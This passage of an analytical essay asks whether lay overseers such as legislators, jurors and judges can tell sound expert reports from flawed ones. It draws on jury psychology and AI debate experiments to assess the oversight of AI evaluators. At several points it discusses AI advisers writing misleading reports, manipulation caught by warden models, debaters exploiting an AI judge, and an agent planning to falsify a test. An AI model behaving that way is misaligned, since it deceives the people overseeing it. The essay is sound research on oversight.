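Shared weaknesses would matter even if both models were well-intentioned. Suppose that an AI adviser writes 100 misleading reports and that a warden would normally miss 20 of them. If half of the 100 came from a blind spot that the two models shared, the warden would miss all 50 of those and 10 of the others, for a total of 60.

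Using a warden from another developer should reduce this risk. In the simulations, low-cost wardens from all seven model families reduced the success of manipulation by the strongest Anthropic, Google and OpenAI models tested. A small version of Gemma, a Google model that anyone can download, was one of the two wardens that best combined protection with few false alarms. A legislature could run a model like that on its own computers, where the developer under examination could not alter it. But models from different companies are often trained on much the same text, so they may still have the same blind spots.

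The warden would also need its own access to the original test records, and the developer usually decides who can see those. In the study, the warden saw only the conversation, which is enough to notice pressure or flattery, but it would probably miss errors in a calm, polite summary of the test results.

A regulator could test a warden by mixing reports that contain known errors with genuine reports and counting how many of the flawed ones it catches. Lay staff could do the counting, but they would need a specialist to write convincing errors, and that specialist would probably leave out the kinds of mistake that nobody in the field has noticed yet.

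## Can lay judges tell sound expertise from unsound?

Psychologists have tested jurors and judges by planting known errors in expert testimony and seeing who notices, much as a regulator might test an AI warden. They look for *sensitivity*, which means believing sound testimony more than unsound testimony. Becoming equally more sceptical of both does not make someone more sensitive.

Jurors' ability to notice weak evidence is useful only if it affects their verdict. Several experiments have found that jurors may notice that a study is weak and still return the same verdict as they would if it were sound.

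### Flaws that jurors notice

Many of the experiments use the same three flaws, which could also spoil a test of an AI system. Suppose an evaluator reports that a new safeguard reduces a model's dangerous answers. The test lacks a *control group* if nobody asked the same questions of the model without the safeguard. It has a *confound* if the model with the safeguard also got easier questions, which could explain the result. *Experimenter bias* can arise if the people grading the answers know which model wrote them and expect the safeguard to work.

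In a 2009 experiment by the psychologists McAuliff, Kovera and Nunez, people eligible for jury service read a summary of a civil case in which an expert described a study. The study was either sound or had one of several flaws, such as a missing control group. Readers thought less of the evidence only when the control group was missing, and none of the flaws changed their verdicts. In *I Spy with My Little Eye*, McAuliff and Duckworth gave 223 people a child abuse case and again found that only a missing control group lowered participants' ratings of the evidence.

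A missing control group may be the easiest of the three to recognise because many people have heard of control groups. In *Juries Judging Science*, Hans (2025) cites a survey in which 60% of American adults could identify the value of a control group. To spot a confound, a juror has to think of another explanation for the result, which often takes some knowledge of the subject.

Accounts of this research differ on whether jurors notice even the missing control group. Kovera's own review, the Association for Psychological Science's *Making Science Clear in Court*, lists it among the flaws jurors failed to recognise. But a 2019 paper by Chorn and Kovera, quoted in Palo Alto University's *Is cross-examination an effective means to educate jurors*, lists it among the flaws they noticed. The 2009 results partly explain the difference, because the missing control group affected what people thought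 of the evidence but not what they decided.

Chorn and Kovera also report that people criticised scientific evidence less when they saw it in a trial than when they reviewed it elsewhere. They suggest that jurors assume evidence admitted at trial is valid. Legislators could make the same mistake by assuming that somebody checked a safety report before the hearing.

A newer experiment, reported in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements* (Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues, 2026), found a similar gap between what people noticed and what they decided. The 360 people whose answers were analysed, half of them with doctorates, read short criminal cases in which a lawyer used memory research to cast doubt on the evidence. Some of the research had about 10 participants and some had about 1,000.

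| Average confidence in the research, out of 100 | About 10 participants | About 1,000 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Lay people, first study | 53 | 68 |
| Lay people, second study | 54 | 65 |
| People with doctorates, first study | 43 | 70 |
| People with doctorates, second study | 50 | 73 |

All four groups trusted the larger studies more, but none reliably rated the suspect as less guilty because of them. In three groups the data favoured no effect on guilt ratings, and in the fourth they were inconclusive. Everyone had first read a glossary of research terms and passed a test on it, so unfamiliar vocabulary probably doesn't explain the result.

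This was not necessarily a mistake. Research on memory in general may reveal little about a particular witness, so a juror could reasonably trust the research more without changing their mind about the suspect. The finding would be more worrying in a case that depended almost entirely on the research.

### Credentials, language and explanation

When jurors cannot follow an expert's reasoning, they may rely on the expert's credentials. Cooper, Bennett and Sukel (1996), in *Complex Scientific Testimony*, tested this with 54 people from around Princeton, New Jersey, who watched a one-hour video of a mock trial in which a man blamed his cancer on PCBs, the chemicals at issue in *Joiner*.

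The man's expert had either outstanding or more modest credentials, and spoke either in fairly plain English or in technical language, with words such as "hepatomegalocytosis". Four graduate students in molecular biology checked that the plain and technical versions gave equivalent information. The company's expert always had outstanding credentials and always used technical language.

| Share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff | Outstanding credentials | Modest credentials |
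|---|---|---|
| Technical language | 91% | 64% |
| Plainer language | 64% | 83% |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that credentials persuade jurors when the testimony is hard to understand. The difference in the bottom row was in the opposite direction but not statistically significant.

The verdicts are weaker evidence than the paper suggests. The top row compares about 11 of 12 jurors with 10 of 16. If credentials made no difference, a gap at least that large would still appear by chance almost one time in five, but Cooper and colleagues report one in a thousand. The jurors' estimates of how likely PCBs were to have caused the cancer support the conclusion better. With technical language, these averaged 96% when the expert had outstanding credentials and 49% when the expert had weaker ones.

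The experiment also did not test whether jurors can tell good evidence from bad, because the expert's evidence was equally good in every version. As Goldman argued, relying on credentials can be sensible when people have nothing better to go on. But it does harm when an expert with an impressive career presents a bad study in language no juror can follow.

Larger experiments have since found less effect from credentials. In *The Message or the Messenger*, Gittings, Giffin and Salerno (2025) ran three studies with 1,853 mock jurors, who heard an expert explain DNA evidence. Neither the expert's education nor gender consistently affected verdicts. Jurors who found the explanation more satisfying thought the witness was more expert, which in turn predicted their verdicts. This suggests that jurors care about what an expert tells them. But people can find a wrong explanation satisfying, so a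 captured evaluator who explains things well could still seem expert to them.

Jurors' existing beliefs about a method can also affect how they judge testimony about it. *Study of Juror Judgments* (Martin and Moore, 2018) describes experiments by Nicholas Schweitzer in which mock jurors watched a forensic examiner testify. The jurors gave more weight to the examiner's experience than to scientific validation of the method, although experience did not seem to affect their verdicts. When the examiner admitted that the analysis might contain errors, jurors gave bite-mark evidence less weight but found fingerprint evidence more credible. Schweitzer thought they might have trusted fingerprints more from the start. An AI evaluator who describes the limits of a test may therefore gain or lose credibility for reasons unrelated to those limits.

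### What real jurors ask and discuss

For a 2003 article, Sanja Kutnjak Ivković and Valerie Hans interviewed 55 jurors who had served in seven civil trials. The jurors said they had judged both the experts and the content of their testimony, contrary to the common criticism that jurors rely mainly on personal impressions. But people do not always know what persuaded them, and few would admit to an interviewer that an expert's appearance had swayed them.

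In a study that Hans recounts, the law professor Shari Seidman Diamond and colleagues recorded the deliberations of 50 civil juries in Arizona, where jurors may submit questions during the trial. Of the 257 questions jurors put to experts, only about 15 concerned credentials or experience, while a third were about what had caused the harm. In the jury room, jurors tried to work out whether the experts were right. Those who understood the evidence best helped the others and tended to have the most influence.

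These jurors took the content seriously. But nobody had planted errors in the testimony, so we cannot tell from the recordings how many errors the jurors missed.

### How judges compare

Judges do not reliably do better, even though they have more practice with expert witnesses. Kovera and McAuliff (2000), in *The effects of peer review and evidence quality on judge evaluations*, asked judges about an expert in a sexual harassment case. The expert had studied how sexually suggestive material affects men's behaviour at work. The study was either sound or had one of the same three flaws, and it either had or had not been peer reviewed.

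Only 17% of the judges would have admitted the evidence, and neither its soundness nor peer review made a difference. If one treats the expert's evidence as the regulator's models were treated earlier, the judges blocked about 83% of both the sound and the unsound, so their control score was

83 − 83 = 0

These judges would have excluded most of the bad science, but also most of the good science. People usually worry about the opposite error, that judges will let bad science in.

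Scientific training helped somewhat. Trained judges rated the sound study higher, and the study with a confound lower, than untrained judges did. But few judges have such training. Hans cites research finding that about 7% of federal judges had majored in science or technology at college.

In 2001 Sophia Gatowski and colleagues published a survey of 400 state trial judges about the factors in *Daubert*. Most supported their role as gatekeepers. But only about one in twenty showed a clear understanding of *falsifiability*, the idea that some possible observation must be able to prove a scientific claim wrong. About as few clearly understood error rates.

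A judge who cannot explain a term to an interviewer may still be able to recognise a bad study. But a judge who does not understand error rates would struggle with a figure like METR's 7%.

Jurors and judges may not be able to rely on lawyers to point out flaws in an expert's research. Kovera's review describes a study in which lawyers read the same material as the judges, and 95% of them would have asked the court to exclude the expert, however good the research was. They rarely mentioned the real problems when describing how they would cross-examine the expert. They questioned the sound study's design as often as the designs of the flawed studies, which would give a jury little help in telling good evidence from bad.

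### What deliberation adds

Most of these experiments asked people to decide alone, but juries, boards and committees can talk before they decide. Salerno, Bottoms and Peter-Hagene (2017), in *Individual versus group decision making*, put 192 students into 32 six-person juries. The students heard a trial adapted from the one Cooper and colleagues had used, in which two experts disagreed about whether PCBs cause cancer.

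One expert had a sound study of PCBs in rats. The other's study had no control group, exposed the rats less realistically and had not been peer reviewed. Both experts had similar credentials and fees, and each side had the sound study in half of the trials. Jurors could therefore identify the better expert only from the content of their testimony.

In every trial, lawyers questioned both experts about their credentials, their fees and how often they testified. In half the trials, a lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study. Jurors rated each expert's credibility from 1 to 6 before and after deliberating.

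| Sound expert's average rating minus the other expert's | Before deliberation | After deliberation |
|---|---|---|
| Lawyers asked only about credentials, fees and past testimony | −0.24 | 0.40 |
| A lawyer also exposed the flaws in the weaker study | 0.07 | 1.55 |

Before they talked to each other, jurors found the two experts about equally credible, even when a lawyer had explained what was wrong with one of the studies. Afterwards they could tell the experts apart, especially if they had heard about the flaws. The sound expert's rating also rose, so the jurors had not become more sceptical of everyone.

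The verdicts are harder to interpret. Salerno and colleagues conclude from a statistical model that deliberation helped only when a lawyer had exposed the flaws. But on their 22-point scale of confidence in the right verdict, jurors' average score rose by almost the same amount whether a lawyer had exposed the flaws (1.23 points) or not (1.25 points).

Only 13 of the 32 juries agreed on the right verdict. About a fifth ran out of time, so roughly as many juries agreed on the wrong verdict as on the right one. This is hard to reconcile with the jurors' individual answers, which on average leaned clearly towards the right verdict both before and after deliberation.

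Salerno and colleagues also classified 1,642 comments that jurors made about the experts. About 80% concerned the content of the testimony, and 14% matters such as credentials and fees. Juries that devoted a larger share of their comments to such matters were more likely to reach the right verdict. The researchers had thought this possible because jurors who had already recognised the better study could use these points to persuade the others.

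With only 32 juries, this result barely reached statistical significance. It also comes from a trial in which the two experts had equally good credentials. If the weaker expert had been more eminent, the same arguments might have misled juries.

*Science in the Jury Box*, a study by Hans and four colleagues, gives more support to group discussion. Mock jurors watched a trial involving DNA from hairs found in a suspect's sweatshirt and understood the evidence better after deliberating. Hans reports that those with less formal education gained the most. A committee may therefore benefit from a few members who know some science, as long as the others listen to them and can still disagree.

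### Where Kovera and Hans disagree

Kovera and Hans have both studied jurors for decades. Kovera concludes in a review that judges, lawyers and juries "poorly evaluate the quality of expert evidence", whereas Hans thinks juries "do a good job in the vast majority" of cases.

They disagree less about the experiments than these statements suggest. Hans cites Kovera's work and accepts that jurors find research methods and statistics difficult and sometimes misjudge competing experts. Their factual disagreement is mainly about how often such misunderstandings lead to wrong verdicts in real trials. Hans thinks this is uncommon, even in complex cases.

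One of Hans's main reasons is that judges and juries usually agree. In a well-known American study from 1966, judges recorded how they would have decided cases that a jury was hearing. They agreed with the jury in 78% of criminal cases and 78% of civil cases. If judges and juries made mistakes independently and equally often, one could work out the share q of cases that each decided correctly:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.78, which gives q ≈ 0.87

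But judges and juries hear the same witnesses, so one persuasive expert can mislead both. If they always made the same mistakes, they would agree in every case, however often they were wrong. Hans acknowledges that judges can be inaccurate too, but points out that they disagree with juries about as often in simple cases as in complex ones. If jurors were misunderstanding difficult evidence, one would expect more disagreement in the complex cases. This is a fair point, but the judges may have been misunderstanding the evidence as well.

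Hans also relies on the legal scholar Richard Lempert, who examined 13 complex trials and found 11 of the verdicts moderately or highly defensible. Hans attributes the other two largely to lawyers and judges. In one, several people with asbestosis, a lung disease, sued a company. The company called no witness to explain that the disease varies, so the jury awarded damages on the assumption that all of them would become as ill as the worst affected. The lawyers may be to blame, but the result was still wrong. Lay principals have little control on their own if they decide correctly only when somebody else exposes the error.

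The rest of the disagreement is about what counts as competence. Kovera asks whether decisions change when the quality of the science changes, while Hans asks whether jurors understand enough to decide the case fairly, which may require much less. In one of Lempert's trials, a trade secrets case, the chemistry seemed to baffle the jurors. Yet nearly all of them favoured a sensible verdict, because they didn't need to understand the chemistry as a scientist would to resolve the dispute.

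Both can be right, as some hypothetical figures show. Suppose that an expert gives flawed testimony in 200 of 1,000 trials, that the verdict depends on it in 10% of those, and that jurors miss half of the flaws. The number of wrong verdicts is

200 × 0.10 × 0.50 = 10

Jurors who missed half of all flaws in expert evidence would be poor judges of science, but only 1% of trials would end in a wrong verdict as a result. Now suppose a regulator makes 1,000 decisions about AI models and receives flawed test reports in 200 of them. If 90% of those 200 decisions depend on the reports, and the regulator also misses half of the flaws, it will make 90 wrong decisions, or 9% of the total. Hans's reassurance depends on jurors having other evidence, such as documents and ordinary witnesses.

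### What mock trials leave out

Mock jurors know that their decisions won't send anyone to prison or cost anyone money. Many are students, and many read a summary or watch a short video, then decide without discussing the case. Wiechert and colleagues warn that their results are not direct evidence about how jurors behave in court. Real jurors have stronger reasons to pay attention and usually more time, so experiments may underestimate them.

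The experiments may also make the task too easy. A missing control group is much simpler than the errors experts make in practice, and researchers have to describe the study clearly enough for an attentive person to find the flaw. In a real trial, the flaw may be on page 200 of a report that no juror reads, and the expert may not know about it.

### Aids that improve judgement

Some aids help lay people understand testimony, while others help them tell good testimony from bad. The difference matters because a juror who understands an expert perfectly may still believe a bad study. In the DNA study, jurors understood the testimony better when they had a notebook with the experts' slides and a glossary, or a checklist to guide their decision. Taking notes and asking questions did not help, perhaps because the trial lasted only an hour.

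Help with numbers can prevent some specific mistakes. Suppose a suspect's DNA matches a sample from a crime scene, and 1% of people would match by chance. Many people conclude that the suspect is 99% likely to be guilty, a mistake known as the *prosecutor's fallacy*. If the sample could have come from any of 10,001 people, about 100 innocent people would match along with the person who left it. Without other evidence, the chance that the suspect left it is only

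1 / 101 ≈ 1%

Hans recommends that experts show such figures in tables, where people can see the other 100.

In the studies that Kovera reviews, cross-examining an expert about the research helped jurors recognise a missing control group, but it did not help when a study failed to measure what it was supposed to or when a psychological test gave unreliable results. An opposing expert usually made jurors doubt both experts, but one who used visual aids to explain the flaws in the research made jurors more sensitive to them.

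Brief training may be more useful than general education. The short lesson on causation described by Hans and Saks improved both jurors' assessments of a study and their verdicts. But Hans cites research in which people with more scientific knowledge were more biased in judging evidence about climate change. In another study, law students and state judges gave higher ratings to social science that supported their own views on the death penalty. A committee member with a science degree and strong feelings about AI might be better at finding faults, but mostly in reports whose conclusions they disliked.

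### What would settle the dispute

A decisive experiment would have juries drawn from the public deliberate over a realistic trial. Some juries would hear a sound study and others the same study with a subtle flaw, such as a confound, and the researchers would compare their verdicts. The experiment would have to be much larger than the one by Salerno and colleagues. If the expert's side won 60% of the time with the sound study and 40% with the flawed one, researchers would need about 95 juries for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With juries of six, that is more than 1,100 people in all.

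If verdicts hardly differed even after jurors received a checklist and a short lesson, Kovera's pessimism would be justified for cases that depend on the science. A large difference would show that lay groups can tell sound expertise from unsound with modest help.

Researchers would also need to know how often real verdicts depend on flawed testimony. They could ask independent scientists to read trial transcripts without knowing the outcome and identify the unsound experts. If juries often sided with those experts when little other evidence supported them, Hans would be wrong that misunderstanding rarely matters. The scientists might share their field's mistakes, but they would be a better check on a jury than a judge who struggled with the same evidence.

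## Does hearing an opposing expert help?

Supporters of competition can accept most of what Kovera found about jurors. If jurors seldom notice a confound on their own, an opposing expert can point it out. In *Daubert*, the Supreme Court similarly counted on cross-examination and contrary evidence to protect jurors from any bad science that judges let through.

Hearing an opposing expert gives a lay principal more control only if it lowers their trust in unsound testimony more than in sound testimony. In most experiments with mock jurors, it has lowered trust in both by similar amounts. Experiments on AI debate have been more encouraging.

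### Criticism that hurts good and bad research alike

Kovera and another psychologist, Lora Levett, published a direct test in 2008. Members of the public read the transcript of a criminal trial in which an expert testified for the defence. Levett and Kovera varied the quality of that expert's research and whether the prosecution called no expert, a standard opposing expert, or one who discussed the methods behind that research.

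Jurors convicted more often when the prosecution called an expert, whether or not the defence's research was sound and whether or not the opposing expert had discussed its methods. An attack on methods should have hurt flawed research the most. Jurors had instead become more sceptical of both experts, which helped the prosecution because the defence had been relying on its expert.

Suppose that jurors who hear only one expert reject 40% of sound experts and 40% of unsound ones, and that an opposing expert raises both figures to 60%. The jurors now reject half as many unsound experts again, but their control score is still

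60 − 60 = 0

A developer could exploit this by hiring a critic to dispute a sound but unwelcome report. It could expect legislators to doubt the report about as much as if it were full of mistakes.

Kovera's explanation, in a review for the Association for Psychological Science, is that opposing testimony made jurors question whether other scientists accepted the research. Jurors may take a disagreement between two witnesses as a sign that the field is divided, even when nearly every specialist agrees with one of them. Cheng's consensus rule would deal with this by giving jurors the other specialists' views.

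The result does not seem limited to one case. *Evaluating and improving the opposing expert safeguard against junk science* (Levett, 2005) reports three more studies, which involved a sexual harassment trial, research on how suggestible children are, and a murder trial. A traditional opposing expert again made jurors sceptical of all expert testimony. Levett also tested improvements meant to correct for jurors' attitudes and for the way experts present their credentials, but the results were inconclusive.

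An opposing expert may help more when jurors also get other help, such as the visual aids in one of the studies Kovera reviews. Deliberation may matter too. The jurors studied by Salerno and colleagues rated a sound expert and a flawed one about equally credible until they deliberated, whereas Levett and Kovera's participants answered an online survey. Salerno's jurors also heard about two rival studies, which they could compare.

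### Experts paid to help or to mislead

In *Competition in the Courtroom*, Boudreau and McCubbins (2009) used maths problems instead of a trial, so they always knew which answer was right. The problems came from the SAT, an American college entrance test, and each had two possible answers. Subjects had 60 seconds per problem. They won 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave a problem blank.

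Before each problem, the experimenters picked two subjects at random to act as experts and showed them the answer. One expert earned 50 cents for every listener who got the problem right and lost 50 cents for every listener who got it wrong. The other had the opposite incentive. Each expert recommended an answer and was free to lie. The listeners, usually 11, knew that one expert wanted to help them and the other to mislead them, but not which was which.

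In some versions, the experts also gave reasons and replied to each other. In others, they paid a fine for lying, or the experimenters checked their statements and replaced false ones with the truth. The table shows some of the results. The "weaker" subjects had SAT maths scores below the group's median.

| Average earnings per problem, in cents | Weaker subjects | Stronger subjects | Easy problems | Difficult problems |
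|---|---|---|---|---|
| No experts | 9 | 16 | 29 | 2 |
| Competing experts | 7 | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| Competing experts who give reasons | 27 | 34 | 45 | 12 |
| Competing experts, $1 fine for lying | 28 | 32 | 44 | 36 |
| Competing experts, $15 fine for lying | 35 | 36 | 53 | 40 |
| Competing experts, every statement checked | 26 | 32 | 45 | 38 |
| Competing experts, half of problems checked | 32 | 29 | 50 | −9 |

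These are estimates from a statistical model, which is why one exceeds 50 cents. A subject who answers every problem and gets a share p right earns an average of 50 × (2p − 1) cents per problem, so 7 cents corresponds to 57% right and 35 cents to 85%.

Hearing competing experts did not by itself help the weaker subjects. If one expert says "a" and the other says "b", a listener who cannot solve the problem learns very little. When the experts had to give reasons, the weaker subjects' earnings rose from 7 to 27 cents.

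Boudreau and McCubbins conclude that reasons closed the gap between weaker and stronger subjects, but their evidence for this is weak. When experts had to pay $1 each time they gave a reason, the gap was 11 cents, almost the same as the 12 cents with competition alone. They treat the gap as closed because the 11 cents was not statistically significant. The evidence that the weaker subjects improved is stronger, although the best of these subjects were good at maths, at the 87th percentile nationally.

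The experts' reasons helped subjects only with easy problems. On difficult ones, subjects earned 12 cents when the experts gave reasons and 13 when they did not. Boudreau and McCubbins suspect that the reasons were too hard to follow, or that the experts ended up accusing each other of lying. This is discouraging for AI oversight, because lay people most need help with questions they cannot work out themselves.

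Fines helped more with difficult problems. With 11 listeners, an expert who lied and paid the $15 fine would lose at least $9.50, while an honest expert could lose at most $5.50, so lying was never profitable. A $1 fine worked nearly as well, even though lying could still be profitable.

When the experimenters checked only half of the problems, chosen at random, subjects lost money on the difficult ones and would have done better to leave them blank. Perhaps they trusted false statements because they thought somebody might have corrected them. Adding a $1 fine for experts caught lying raised earnings on these problems to 43 cents, but a $2 fine raised them only to 14. A larger fine should not work so much worse, so the figures for single conditions are probably unreliable.

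The fines and checks also depended on the experimenters knowing every answer. A regulator can fine an evaluator for a false report only if it finds out the report is false.

### Debates about a story the judge has not read

Researchers who study AI debate often give debaters more knowledge than the judge by asking about a story that only the debaters have read in full. In two 2022 experiments by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, human debaters defended different answers to reading comprehension questions. Judges had 90 seconds to look at the story, and the debaters had at most one chance to refute each other. Debate did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy.

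Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, changed several things at once. Their judges could not read the science fiction stories being debated, which averaged about 28,000 characters, but the debaters could quote short passages that the software marked as genuine. After each round, the judge could ask questions and decide whether to continue. Nineteen people, most of them from New York University's debate team, served as both debaters and judges.

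For comparison, judges also questioned a single *consultant*, who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong one otherwise. Judges chose correctly in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score only about 92.5%, because some questions were ambiguous.

When an expert is equally likely to argue for either answer, the gap between how often the judge rejects wrong and right advice is

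control = 2 × accuracy − 1

This gives 68 percentage points for debate and 48 for consultancy.

Consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In about half of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get a dishonest consultant to reveal the crucial evidence, which an opposing debater could have quoted.

In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater had left out useful evidence, and in a quarter the judge had stopped after one round. Judges were also overconfident, being right only 88% of the time when they were at least 95% sure of their answer.

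Michael and colleagues also tried GPT-4 in place of the human experts. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies. GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges, who did better when it argued for the wrong answer than for the right one. Debate may therefore matter more as AI systems become better at misleading people, but the differences between the GPT-4 and human results could be due to chance.

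The study has some weaknesses. Six of the 19 participants belonged to the research team, and the team added consultancies months after the debates began. The researchers saw little sign of the obfuscated arguments that had troubled Barnes and Christiano, which is not very surprising, since a few quotations can usually settle a question about a short story.

Akbir Khan and colleagues used a similar design in 2024, in which AI debaters could read a text that the judge could not. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, report that debate substantially helped Khan's human judges and also helped weaker AI judges, which did better than with a single adviser. Making the debaters more persuasive improved the results further.

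### Debates about science, without a shared text

Carro and colleagues' own study, from October 2026, had no hidden text. Its five experiments involved 507 people in all and covered ten scientific and technical subjects, such as nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants had to decide, for example, whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them. Each participant chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy made three arguments of up to 100 words.

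Another group questioned a single copy that argued for either the right or the wrong answer. About half of the participants started with a false general belief about the subject, for example that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft.

| Share of people choosing the right answer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, everyone (92 people) | 41% | 58% |
| Debate, people with a true general belief | 62% | 70% |
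| Debate, people with a false general belief | 20% | 44% |
| Single consultant, everyone (80 people) | 51% | 49% |

Nineteen people in the debate group switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Those who began with a false belief improved the most, but even after the debate they were right less than half the time.

The consultant raised people's average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving their answers. In the debate group, confidence rose from 58 to 68. A minister with one persuasive adviser could easily become more confident without being better informed.

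In this study, the evidence that debate helped is stronger than the evidence that it worked better than a single adviser. The debate group started ten percentage points lower, so it had more room to improve. Afterwards it was nine points ahead, but with groups this small, a gap that large would appear by chance about one time in four.

Some participants read a debate on one question and then answered a different question about the same subject. Only 58% were right, which is not clearly better than chance. Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit of reading a debate carries over to related questions, but a larger experiment would have to confirm this.

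The majority answer of three people who read the same debate was right 43% of the time before they read it and 63% after. Talking to each other for three to ten minutes made people more confident but no more accurate. Salerno's mock jurors gained more from talking, but they had up to half an hour.

### AI models as judges

An overseer with thousands of disputed claims to settle might want AI models to judge the debates. Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges. When the models had no instructions about what to believe, debate significantly improved the accuracy of only one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, which could be chance, but Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, fell from 72% to 48%.

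The larger models already knew most of the answers, so they had little to gain from a debate and could be misled by a clever false argument. To imitate mistaken people, the researchers told some judges to hold a false belief about the subject. Debate then raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 4% to 20%, but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 13% to 8%. These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers also told the models to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reasons, and a model might have followed one instruction at the expense of the other.

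Adding more copies of the same judge did not reliably help. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a lone judge with the true belief gave in more often (26%) than a lone judge with the false belief (18%). Requiring the panel to agree on an answer reduced its accuracy. Discussion did improve the accuracy of panels of seven judges drawn from different models, from 58% to 64%. These judges also had different fictional identities, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models.

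Developers could also train AI debaters against an AI judge. Wells and colleagues tried this in 2026 and got more accurate answers to maths problems, but the debaters learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. A regulator that relied on such a judge would need to keep comparing its decisions with people's.

### Why the courtroom and debate results differ

The debate studies are less uniform than their headline results suggest.

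| Share of right answers | One adviser | Two debaters |
|---|---|---|
| People judging human experts on a hidden story | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 on a hidden story | 80% | 78% |
| People judging Claude Opus 4.5 on science | 49% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 judging Claude Opus 4.5 on science | 77% | 79% |

Some of the contrast between the debate and courtroom results comes from the different choices that judges and jurors face. In these debates, the judge has to pick between two answers, exactly one of which is right, so doubting both debaters equally favours neither. A juror who doubts both experts can ignore them and decide on the other evidence, as Levett and Kovera's jurors may have done when they convicted more often. Debate judges can show general scepticism only by reporting less confidence, but in Carro's study their confidence rose.

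A text that both sides can quote seems to help a great deal. It lets the judge check part of the dispute, as verifiable evidence does in Milgrom and Roberts's model. Human judges were right 84% of the time when human debaters could quote a story, and 58% when AI debaters argued about science without a text to quote. The questions and judges also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the text. But in a 2024 study of AI judges by Zachary Kenton and colleagues, debate without a text hidden from the judge did not consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

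Debate experiments also give the two sides equal skill and equal access to the evidence, which trials often do not. Michael and colleagues mention critics of American criminal justice who point out that prosecutors have more money than the defence and better access to forensic laboratories and crime scenes.

Evenly matched experts are not enough, though. Boudreau and McCubbins's experts had equal knowledge and opposite incentives, every problem had a known right answer, and the listeners had money at stake. The weaker listeners still learned nothing until the experts gave reasons or faced a penalty. Mock jurors usually have less at stake, but this experiment makes it unlikely that better incentives alone would solve their problem.

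Being able to ask questions does not explain the difference either. Michael's judges could ask them, but Carro's debate judges improved without being able to, and the people who questioned a single consultant did not improve. Questions probably help most when someone else present knows that an answer is false.

### What a dispute between AI evaluators would have

If an opposing evaluator had joined METR at the Senate hearing on the Hugging Face attack, the senators could have questioned both about the same agent transcripts. A senator does not need technical training to understand a quoted sentence in which an agent plans to falsify a test.

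But the opposing evaluator would have needed the same transcripts as METR. With only the published excerpts, it could not have pointed to a passage that METR had overlooked. Like the jurors in Levett and Kovera's study, the senators might then have trusted both experts less.

There is a right answer to whether a particular agent falsified a test, but whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate depends partly on how much risk people should accept, so two honest evaluators could disagree without either making a mistake. Two evaluators who share a blind spot may also both miss the truth, whereas in the debate experiments one side always defends it.

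Whether the two evaluators were equally skilled and had strong incentives would depend on who paid them. Two nonprofits might be more evenly matched than a developer and its critics, but their staff may know each other and be reluctant to fight in public. A committee could improve its chances of judging correctly by dividing the dispute into narrow factual questions and giving both evaluators the same records.

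### An experiment to settle the matter

Researchers could train dangerous abilities into some AI models and leave them out of others, so that they know which models have them. Evaluators would then write reports on the models, half of them sound and half with a serious error. Some errors should be subtle, since reasons helped Boudreau and McCubbins's subjects only with easy problems. Legislative staff or company directors would then decide whether to accept each report.

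Some participants would see only the report, while others would also hear an opposing evaluator who attacked every report, sound or not. Suppose that people reject 60% of flawed reports and 40% of sound ones without an opponent, and 70% and 30% with one. The control score would double from 20 to 40 points. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, the researchers would need about 180 people for each combination of report and opposition, or more than 700 in all. With two more groups of the same size, they could test an opponent who has the full records and can quote from them.

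If the opponent made people reject more reports of both kinds, Levett and Kovera's finding would hold for AI evaluators, and paying for a second opinion would mostly increase doubt. If the score rose only when the opponent could quote the records, a legislature would do better to secure access to those records before paying experts to debate them.

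## Do admissibility rules keep unreliable experts out?

If lay people find it hard to choose between two experts, it would help if they never heard the unreliable ones. American judges have screened experts for decades. Under *Frye*, the earlier standard, they check whether specialists accept a method. Since 1993, *Daubert* has required federal judges to assess reliability themselves.

Judging how well admissibility rules have worked requires knowing what share of unsound experts they kept out, and what share of sound ones. Courts don't record this, so researchers have had to use things they can count, such as how often defendants move their cases to another court.

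### Whether the choice of test matters

When someone sues an out-of-state company in a state court, the company can often move the case to a federal court, which is called *removal*. It has 30 days to decide, so it usually knows little about the evidence when it does. Federal courts use *Daubert*, so if *Daubert* is harder on plaintiffs' experts than *Frye*, companies sued in *Frye* states have an extra reason to remove their cases. They lose that reason when the state adopts *Daubert* too.

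Cheng and Yoon (2005), in *Does Frye or Daubert Matter?*, used this to compare the two tests. Edward Cheng is the law professor who later proposed the consensus rule. Connecticut switched to *Daubert* in 1997, while New York kept *Frye*. The yearly counts for Connecticut and five nearby New York counties give these averages:

| Share of state injury and other tort cases moved to federal court | 1994–1996 | 1998–2000 |
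|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 0.31% | 0.30% |
| Five New York counties | 0.57% | 0.70% |

Connecticut's rate fell by 0.14 percentage points relative to New York's, as one would expect if *Daubert* were stricter, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the two states' rates had also grown from 0.14 to 0.46 points between 1994 and 1996, before Connecticut changed its rule.

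Cheng and Yoon then looked at 16 states from 1994 to 2000, adjusting for differences between states and between years. Following *Daubert* lowered the removal rate by an estimated 0.005 percentage points. They concluded that the choice of test makes no practical difference, and suggested that the *Daubert* decision had instead made judges everywhere more alert to bad science. But the margin of error ran from about −0.18 to +0.17 points. The average rate in *Frye* states was about 0.8%, so the true effect could have been a rise or fall of about a fifth.

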